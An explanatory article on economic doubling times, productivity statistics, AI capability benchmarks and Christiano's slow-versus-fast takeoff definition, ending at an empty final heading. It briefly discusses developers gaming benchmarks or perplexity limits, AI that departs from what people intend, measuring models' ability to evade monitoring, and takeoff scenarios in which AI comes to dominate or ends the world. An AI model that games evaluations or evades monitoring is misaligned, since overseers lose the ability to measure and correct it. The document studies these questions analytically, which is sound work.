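# Economic doubling time and productivity growth as measures of AI's impact

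## Growth rates, doubling times and productivity explained

The doubling time of an economy is the number of years its output takes to double. Productivity growth is the increase in output from a given amount of work, or from work and other inputs together. Economists have long used both to compare countries and periods, and some AI researchers and executives now propose them as measures of AI's impact. They reason that if AI is changing the world as much as they expect, output should grow faster, and anyone can look for the change in figures that governments already publish.

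### Output and prices

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of what a country produces. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figure, defines it in *Gross domestic product (GDP)* as the value of the final goods and services produced in the country. This equals everything that industry and government produce minus what they use up in producing it. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. *Gross Domestic Product*, an introduction to the statistic, gives the example of a coat, which counts toward GDP while its fabric, dyes, buttons and zippers do not, because the price of the coat already covers them. GDP also equals the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government spending, and exports minus imports.

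If every price rose by 5% and nothing else changed, GDP in dollars would rise by 5% even though the economy produced no more. Statisticians therefore adjust GDP for price changes to get real GDP. For most components of GDP, according to BEA's *Glossary* (2016), they divide the dollar value by an index of the matching prices. From here on, "growth" means growth in real GDP. The adjustment can be large. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that American output grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars and 4.3% in real terms, with rising prices accounting for the difference.

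Gross world product is the sum of all countries' real GDP. The World Bank estimates that it was about $133 trillion in 2015 and $180 trillion in 2025, in 2021 prices and adjusted for price differences between countries. Strictly, a claim that AI is transforming the world economy is a claim about this total, and American figures cover only part of it.

### Doubling times

Suppose output grows by a fraction g every year, so that g is 0.02 when growth is 2%. After one year output is (1 + g) times what it was, after two years (1 + g)², and after T years (1 + g)^T. The doubling time is the T at which this multiple reaches 2:

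(1 + g)^T = 2

Taking logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1 + g) = ln 2, and therefore

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. When g is small, ln(1 + g) is very close to g itself. eCampusOntario's *The Rule of 70*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, uses this to derive a shortcut: divide 70 by the growth rate in percent. The shortcut works well at ordinary rates and badly at the rates that appear in some forecasts about AI. At 100% a year it gives 0.7 years, when the answer is plainly one.

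| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Rule of 70 (years) | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 35.0 | 1.2 |
| 2.5% | 28.1 | 28.0 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| 19% | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1,024 |

Gross world product grew by about 3.4% a year on average between 2000 and 2025, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 21 years.

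Doubling times make an acceleration easier to see than percentages do, partly because people have a better feel for years than for compound growth. eCampusOntario puts typical growth in real GDP per person at 2 to 3% a year in developed economies, and at about 7% in China over the last forty years. That difference of four or five percentage points means real GDP per person doubles in a decade rather than in 25 to 35 years.

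A chart of output in dollars curves upward even when the growth rate is constant, because 2% of a large economy is more than 2% of a small one. Readers can therefore mistake steady growth for acceleration. Doubling time avoids this problem because it stays the same under steady growth and falls only if the growth rate rises.

A given change in the growth rate alters the doubling time much more when growth is slow. Going from 2% to 2.5% growth shortens the doubling time by seven years, while going from 30% to 30.5% shortens it by two weeks. All large rich economies now grow slowly, so small changes in their growth rates look dramatic when expressed as doubling times. An economy that isn't growing has no doubling time.

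"Doubling time" can refer to two different quantities. The projected doubling time is how long output would take to double if today's growth rate held, while the observed doubling time is the number of years since output was half its present size. The two are equal under steady growth but can differ by decades after a jump in growth. If an economy that has grown at 2% for generations grows at 10% for a single year, its projected doubling time immediately drops to 7.3 years, while its observed doubling time is still about 31 years.

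### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If a firm makes 1,000 units in 100 hours, its productivity is 10 units an hour. If better software lets it make 1,250 units in the same 100 hours, productivity rises 25%, to 12.5 units an hour. Productivity rises by the same amount if the firm still makes 1,000 units but needs only 80 hours. The gain is then 20 freed hours instead of extra output, and those hours may become other work, leisure or unemployment.

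Productivity can even rise while output falls, as a footnote in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* notes. That source comes from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the country's productivity figures. If the firm cuts back to 900 units and 80 hours, it makes 11.25 units an hour, 12.5% more than at the start. So AI that replaced workers without adding to production would raise labor productivity and leave GDP unchanged.

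For small changes, productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours, so productivity can rise because output grows or because hours fall. BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) has examples of both. Between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, output in US nonfarm business grew by 2.7% a year and hours by 0.4%, so productivity grew by 2.3% a year. In manufacturing over the same period, output grew by only 0.1% a year, and most of the 0.3% yearly rise in productivity came from falling hours. Nonfarm business productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since 1947, a pace that doubles output per hour in about 32 years. Between 2007 and 2019 it grew by 1.5% a year, which would double output per hour in about 47 years.

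The hours in the productivity ratio are those worked by employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers. BLS counts coffee breaks and machine downtime as hours worked, but not paid vacation, according to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the agency's handbook. Work done by an AI system adds to output if someone sells the result, but adds nothing to hours. The headline figure covers only the nonfarm business sector, which made up about 76% of American GDP in 2023 and excludes general government, nonprofit institutions and farms. Statisticians estimate the output of government and nonprofits mainly from what their workers are paid, so measured productivity there would hardly grow even if workers got much more done. If an AI tool helps a public school or a nonprofit hospital get more done, the gain will not show up in the headline figure.

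Labor productivity does not distinguish between a better-run firm and a better-equipped one. BLS illustrates this with three imaginary companies that dig trenches. Alice's has ten people with hand tools and digs a mile a day. Bob's digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so its labor productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees. Counting all inputs, the two firms are equally efficient, and Bob's higher output per hour comes entirely from having more capital for each hour of work. When capital per hour of work rises across an economy, economists call it capital deepening. Carlos's company also has two people and an excavator, but it digs a mile and a half a day.

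The extra half mile is a difference in total factor productivity (TFP). In growth accounting, an economy's TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. It includes the effects of anything not measured separately, such as new technology, better management, economies of scale, and the movement of workers and money from weak firms to strong ones. TFP should rise if AI makes the whole economy more efficient, but several other things would also raise it. BLS does not produce a separate measure of AI's contribution, according to its *Questions and Answers*. The agency counts software as capital, and any efficiency that AI brings is included in the general productivity figures.

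### Reading a published growth rate

A growth rate is already a percentage, so a change in it is easy to misstate. If growth goes from 2% to 3% a year, it has risen by one percentage point, or 50 percent. Someone who writes that AI will "raise growth by 1 percent" could mean a move from 2% to 3%, which cuts the doubling time from 35 years to about 23, or a move from 2% to 2.02%, which cuts it by four months.

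Gross world product rose by about 35% between 2015 and 2025, an average of 3.1% a year with compounding. BEA calculates average growth with a variant of the compound-interest formula. For a ten-year span, this means dividing the later level by the earlier one, taking the tenth root, and subtracting one. Dividing 35% by ten gives a higher figure, 3.5%, because it ignores compounding.

Quarterly figures cause the most trouble. BEA publishes most of them at annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for four quarters:

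((this quarter / last quarter)⁴ − 1) × 100

In BEA's worked example, real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of 1.0%, or 4.0% annualized. Likewise, the 4.3% annualized rate for the third quarter of 2026 means that the economy grew by just under 1.1% from the previous quarter.

Annualizing a quarter's growth rate makes it comparable with a year's, but it also magnifies anything unusual about that quarter, so doubling times should not be computed from a single quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charted annualized American growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second, 0.2% in the fourth, and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. At those rates, the American economy would double in about 690, 18, 350 and 16 years, respectively.

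The four-quarter rate, which compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, is steadier. Annualized labor productivity growth rose from 1.4% in BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) to 4.9% a quarter later, the highest since 2020, while the four-quarter rate rose from 2.2% to 2.4%. A headline could accurately report either change. The four-quarter rate also changes less when the agencies revise their data. BLS initially estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6% annualized, then raised it by 1.3 percentage points within weeks. The same revision raised the four-quarter rate only from the 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%, because that rate includes a single quarter's growth once, while annualizing compounds it four times.

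Even "growth in 2026" is ambiguous. It can mean growth from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026, or from the 2025 average to the 2026 average, and BEA warns that readers mistake one for the other. Suppose quarterly output stays at 100 throughout one year, then rises to 101, 102, 103 and 104 over the next. Output grew by 4% from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, but by 2.5% from one yearly average to the next.

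### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose AI lets an economy produce 10% more than it otherwise would, and businesses take ten years to adopt it fully. Growth is about one percentage point higher during those ten years, then returns to its old rate. Output stays permanently 10% above the path it would otherwise have followed. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate, which makes the gap in output widen every year.

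The table starts with output of 100 and growth of 2% a year. It compares the 10% gain spread over ten years with a permanent extra percentage point of growth.

| Year | No AI gain | One-time 10% gain | One point more growth, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 181 |
| 30 | 181 | 199 | 243 |
| Output reaches 200 in about year | 35 | 30 | 23 |

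After ten years the two AI columns are the same to the nearest whole number. A doubling time projected during that decade would be about 24 years in either case. With the one-time gain, however, the economy takes 30 years to double, and the doubling time then returns to 35 years.

Even perfect growth figures from the first ten years could not distinguish a level effect from a lasting rise in growth, so forecasters have to reason from how AI produces the gain. If AI takes over a fixed set of tasks and then stops improving, the result is a level effect, however large. Growth stays higher only if the gains continue, either because AI keeps taking over new tasks or because it speeds up the invention of other things. A long enough series of overlapping level effects would look exactly like faster growth in the statistics.

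## Deciding whether to judge AI by growth or by test scores

AI companies usually report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that each new model attempts. Sometimes they announce that they have reached, or are close to, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. People who prefer to measure growth argue that a model can score well, or be called AGI, without making anyone better off.

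### Two tests based on growth

In 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that AI should be judged by economic growth. In the podcast interview *Satya Nadella*, Patel asked what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue grew tenfold, and Nadella replied that GDP growth had to come first. He argued that anyone who compares AI to the Industrial Revolution should be able to point to growth on that scale. He dismissed companies' own AGI announcements as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." For developed countries, he gave rough figures of 7%, and 5% after inflation.

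At 10% annual growth, the world economy would double in about seven years instead of 21, and a rich country growing at 5% would double its output in 14 years instead of 35. The 2% growth rate of developed countries is already adjusted for inflation, so Nadella was wrong to suggest that they grow at about zero after inflation. To meet his test, rich countries would have to grow about two and a half times as fast as they do now.

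Microsoft has a commercial interest in how people judge AI. Nadella told Patel that AI workloads were "manna from heaven" for cloud companies because they need so much computing, and Patel put Microsoft's AI revenue at $13 billion a year. Microsoft had also invested billions in OpenAI. Under their agreement at the time, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when a system qualified, so Microsoft could have lost a great deal if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. This may help explain why Nadella brought up AGI announcements, though it doesn't make his growth test a bad one. The headline of Tangermann's article, *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*, went further than Nadella did. Nadella complained of slow growth while describing fast-rising demand for AI.

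Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, set a much higher threshold in 2020. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. The economy now grows about 3% a year, so her threshold is about 30%, which would double output every 2.6 years. Holden Karnofsky had already used the term more loosely, according to the *ETAI White Paper* (2024) from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. Both definitions concern AI's effects on the world, while definitions of AGI concern its abilities.

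Cotra's measure is conditional because it assumes that everyone who could profit from using the AI does so. If regulators banned software that could do most office work, or managers took twenty years to reorganize around it, world growth could stay at 3%. The software would still meet her definition if growth would have reached 30% with everyone who could profit from it using it. Statistical agencies can't observe that 30%. Economists have to calculate it from a model of the economy, and those with different models may disagree about whether the same software qualifies. Nadella's threshold is lower, at 10%, but growth has to reach it in the published figures.

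### How well the case for growth holds up

GDP weights each task by what people pay for it, while most benchmarks weight their questions equally. An AI that masters nine of the ten tasks on a test scores 90%, but if customers spend nine-tenths of their money on the tenth task, it can do only 10% of the work by value. Weighting by spending is an advantage of growth as a measure, although prices are an imperfect guide to value. They depend on what people can afford, and they fall when AI makes something cheaper to produce. If translation became almost free and people bought only somewhat more of it, spending on translation would shrink to almost nothing, and even a large further improvement would hardly affect GDP.

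Growth also depends on whether AI works reliably inside organizations. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish 60% of ten-step jobs in which a single error ruins the result. At 99% per step, it will finish 90%. So a four-point gain on a test of single steps can turn a system that needs constant checking into one that a firm can mostly leave alone. Firms then have to change how they work, which Nadella expected to be the main obstacle.

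Growth depends on how capable AI is and how much firms use it, among other things, so it is a poor measure of any one of these factors. If output keeps growing at 2%, AI may be too weak to matter, or it may be strong but firms may have barely started using it.

Growth is harder to game than a benchmark in at least one sense. A company can train its model on questions much like those in a test, or publish only its best scores, but it can do very little to change GDP. Even $1 billion in fictitious sales would add less than a thousandth of a percent to gross world product. It is easier to mislead by choosing which growth figure to cite, because annualized American growth varies so much that one quarter can imply a doubling time of centuries and another less than two decades.

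A company can also claim credit for growth that it did not cause. China grew rapidly for decades, mostly without modern AI, by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Rich countries have less room to catch up, so 5% growth there would be better evidence of something new.

Benchmarks also stop being useful once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, because scores bunch together near 100% and no longer show which model is better. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, a summary of a podcast interview, Cotra describes scores as following an S-curve and leveling off, after which researchers build a harder test. Output has no maximum, so growth does not saturate. But small effects are hard to detect in growth figures. AI could add a few tenths of a percentage point to growth for years before anyone could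 distinguish the gain from the economy's ordinary swings.

Nadella judges how fast to expand by watching revenue from inference, the running of finished models for customers, rather than waiting for GDP growth. Patel pointed out that 10% growth would mean roughly $10 trillion in extra output every year, and asked why Microsoft was not spending $800 billion on computing instead of $80 billion. Nadella answered that supply has to match demand at some point.

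### What capability tests offer

A capability test can produce a result within weeks of a model's release, and the result concerns that model alone. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons for individual models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

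METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the agent's record. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so

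50% time horizon = 2^(a/b)

An agent with a = 7 and b = 1 would have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and this agent's would be 49 minutes, because it is more likely to succeed on shorter tasks.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

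AI time horizons, which measure the tasks a model can finish by how long they take a person, have lengthened very quickly. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow about tenfold in a year. By comparison, American labor productivity rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

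No known formula converts task length in hours into dollars of output, so the contrast is less strange than it looks. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. It measures task length by how long the work takes people new to the task, who are slower than employees who already know the project. METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged all of their work than when a program checked the result.

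Researchers can check a capability test by repeating it, but they can't check AI's effect on growth by rerunning 2026 without AI. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The trend was more reliable than any single horizon, because the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

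Even if AI time horizons double steadily, ability may not grow steadily, because equal gains in the horizon can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take people 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

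METR's test also began to saturate. Its older set had so few long tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap between verifiable tasks and those that require judgment matters for growth because much paid work has no answer that a program can check.

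### Using a test score as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using a capability measure to decide when AI developers should hold back. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argued that better prediction is the main source of AI's progress, so developers could compare perplexity across companies and base shared safety standards on it.

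A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

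OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, then backed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

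Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's trend and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they practice tasks such as coding and developers reward good results. According to a Chinese news report on the article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same pretraining score but rated 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, at 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

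OpenAI's own perplexity figures support this objection. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only perplexity would have missed most of the progress between them.

Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the model predicts text a little worse but is about as capable, and so stay within the limit. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Davidmanheim thought most other measures would be even easier to game, but agreed that limiting pretraining alone was not enough. He added that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers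 their perplexity per token, so developers would have to correct for this before comparing scores.

A company can gain by cheating on a test in either direction, raising a model's score to help sell it or lowering the score to stay under a limit. GDP is much harder to manipulate, but it changes too late to be used to limit training, because a model can't affect output until it is finished and widely used. Some researchers expect AI to become dangerous before it speeds up growth.

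### Which measure suits which question

Neither growth nor test scores are a good guide to danger on their own, so some researchers look inside AI companies. Cotra would most like to know whether the companies are making discoveries faster, which is a measure of productivity in a single industry, but she warns that this evidence may come too late. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Kaplan would also measure how well models can evade monitoring.

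| Question | Suitable measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is AI? | Time horizons, indexes of overall capability, perplexity | Tests saturate, and their tasks are tidier than real work |
| How widely is it used? | Surveys of firms and workers, revenue from inference | Heavy use need not mean large benefits |
| Is it making people richer? | Real GDP per person, labor productivity | Both change slowly and for many reasons besides AI |
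| Is danger near? | AI's share of AI research, its ability to evade monitoring, the quality of human oversight | Much of the data comes from the companies under scrutiny |

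## Using doubling times to say how fast AI is transforming the world

Researchers who expect AI to speed up economic growth disagree about how abruptly it will do so. They use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to a dominant one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These labels are hard to apply because, as the research group AI Impacts notes in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, people are usually vague about what would count as a takeoff. Describing takeoff speed by how long the economy takes to double makes the disagreement more precise.

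### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He also expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year doubling.

If world output grew by 20% a year for four years and then by 100% in the fifth, takeoff would be slow, because output would have doubled over four years (1.2⁴ is about 2.07) before it doubled in one. If growth jumped from 3% to 100%, takeoff would be fast, because output would have risen by only 13% in the previous four years. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost every takeoff would count as slow, since output normally at least doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling.

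A slow takeoff in this sense would still mean faster world economic growth than at any time in modern history. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, whereas the five-year average of world growth last exceeded 5% in 1974, according to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*.

Christiano wanted to settle what the world will look like just before the most powerful AI arrives. He expected AI that could make output grow by, say, 50% a year to come before AI that could make it grow by 100%, and he guessed that years would separate the two. If so, AI would already have visibly changed the world by the time governments and safety researchers faced the most dangerous systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, disagrees. In a written debate with Christiano in 2021, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the world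 suddenly ended.

Their disagreement affects what people should do now. If takeoff is fast, whoever builds the first very powerful AI controls the whole process and can act without lobbying anyone, so getting the technical details right beforehand matters most. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should put more of their effort into gaining influence over governments and companies.

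By April 2025, 221 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered a question based on Christiano's definition, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), and they gave slow takeoff a 57% chance. The figure was also 57% that October. At that time, forecasters on a related question, WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), gave a 43% chance that output would double within any four years before 2050. Someone who doubts that very fast growth will come by 2050 can still think that, if it comes, it will build up over several years.

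The sooner someone expects AI to far exceed human ability, the harder it is for them to expect a slow takeoff, because weaker AI has less time to double the economy first. Suppose a one-year doubling of output begins in January 2030. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must first double over a four-year interval, and the latest possible one begins in January 2026. If output grew by about 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by an average of 25% a year over the next three years to double in that interval.

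### Past doublings of world output

Christiano's expectations came partly from economic history. In 2017 he listed how long each doubling of world output had taken over the last two thousand years. The ratios in the last column follow from his rounded figures.

| Doubling ended in about | Years it took | Previous doubling time divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | |
| 1570 | 600 | 1.7 |
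| 1765 | 200 | 3.0 |
| 1860 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 1900 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 1960 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 1975 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 1995 | 20 | 0.8 |

Growth became much faster over this period, but no doubling took less than a third as long as the one before it. In a fast takeoff, a doubling would take roughly a quarter as long as the previous one, or less. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives similar ratios between successive doubling times from another data set, compiled by David Roodman. The ratios are between 2 and 3 for the four doublings from 1100 to 1913 and below 2 for the five since. Even the Industrial Revolution was therefore a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

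Christiano thought growth would probably accelerate again. To illustrate this, he extended his list with doublings that took 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years. The first would end in 2025, though he had little idea whether the sequence would start then or decades later. On that schedule, output would now need to grow by about 7% a year to double again by 2035, but it has lately grown by about 3%. One critic of the list replied that world growth had slowed from around 6% a year in the mid-1960s to only about 3.5% three doublings later. The critic could find no earlier case in which growth had slowed over so many doublings.

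Even recent doubling times depend on which goods economists count. Christiano took his figures from estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, choosing a version that leaves out the value of new kinds of goods. By those figures, the doubling after 1995 was still unfinished in 2017. In Roodman's data, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

AI Impacts went back further to see whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. It took estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, most of them also DeLong's, and looked for periods when output doubled in n years without having previously doubled in 4n years. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and there is no record of it having previously doubled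 in 24,000 years or less.

The second case depends on very sparse records. Before 10,000 BC, output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and it would have needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double. At that pace a doubling would have taken 45,000 years, so AI Impacts judged that an earlier doubling within 24,000 years was unlikely. The Middle Ages nearly provided another case. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

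Nobody measured output in 4000 BC, so the early figures combine population estimates with an assumption that output per person hardly changed. An ancient doubling of output is therefore an estimated doubling of population. The estimates are also centuries or millennia apart, so they miss any burst or collapse between two dates. According to a May 2020 note on the check, its spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong".

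Christiano had meant to set a threshold that economic growth had never crossed. When someone pointed him to these two cases, he accepted that he had probably been wrong, but he doubted the numbers and suspected that later revisions would make the early accelerations look more gradual. The two cases are weak evidence that fast takeoffs have happened before. If they did, each took a thousand years or more, so they don't show how quickly AI could spread.

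### When a slow takeoff looks fast

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test. The part of the economy that AI produces might grow very quickly for many years while it was too small to notice in world output. By the time it was large enough to notice, it might be about to overtake the rest of the economy.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Let human output stay at 1, and let AI output, A, grow k-fold every year. Output doubles over the next year when

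1 + kA = 2(1 + A)

which gives

A = 1 / (k − 2)

Suppose k is 3, so AI output triples each year while human output stays at 1. The one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1, and over the next year AI output rises to 3 and total output rises from 2 to 4. Four years before the doubling began, AI output was 1/81, or about 0.01. Total output therefore rose from about 1.01 to 2.00 over those four years, just short of doubling.

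Christiano pointed out that human output would also be growing, which is enough to close the gap. With 3% background growth, the total rises 2.2-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow. But if AI output grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 0.125 and the total has risen from 1.00 to about 1.13, so takeoff is fast.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Rise in total output over the previous four years, human output constant | The same, with human output growing 3% a year |
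|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.0 | 2.9-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.98-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 0.125 | 1.13-fold | 1.3-fold |

The second column assumes constant human output. If human output grows by 3%, the column's figures are 3% lower. Total output never doubles within a year if human output is constant and AI output grows twofold or less. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is just under threefold growth in AI output if human output is constant, and about 3.2-fold if human output grows by 3%.

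Gross world product is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates, without the World Bank's adjustment for price differences between countries. If AI output triples every year, it is already about $1.5 trillion a year four years before the one-year doubling begins, which is hard to miss. If it grows tenfold every year, it is about $1.5 billion a year at that point, less than many companies produce.

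When Christiano wrote his reply, he thought AI's economic output was more than tripling each year, which by itself would imply a fast takeoff. But he expected the real takeoff to be slower than the model's, mainly because people and AI are complements. Together they produce more than they would separately, so AI raises total output well before it can replace people. AI research also needs computers and large experiments, and doubling the number of AI researchers would not double the supply of either. Investment in AI can't keep multiplying once it is a noticeable part of the economy.

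Other forces could make takeoff faster. If half of all AI labor went into improving AI, while only a small minority of people did such work, progress could speed up once AI matched the output of millions of workers rather than billions. Christiano also expected each additional AI system to become more valuable as AI improved, so AI's economic output could accelerate even if its computing power grew steadily.

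Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to a much more sudden jump. He was most uncertain about how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative, and thought slow takeoff very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars. One person who disagreed with him thought that people and AI would complement each other so little that forecasters could ignore the effect. Who is right probably depends on how long AI remains unable to do some necessary part of most jobs.

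Because so much of Christiano's probability lies near the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, the label may matter little, and the growth rate of AI output is more informative. With 3% background growth, AI output growing 3.2-fold a year would produce a slow takeoff and 3.3-fold a fast one, but people living through them would hardly notice the difference.

### Danger before growth

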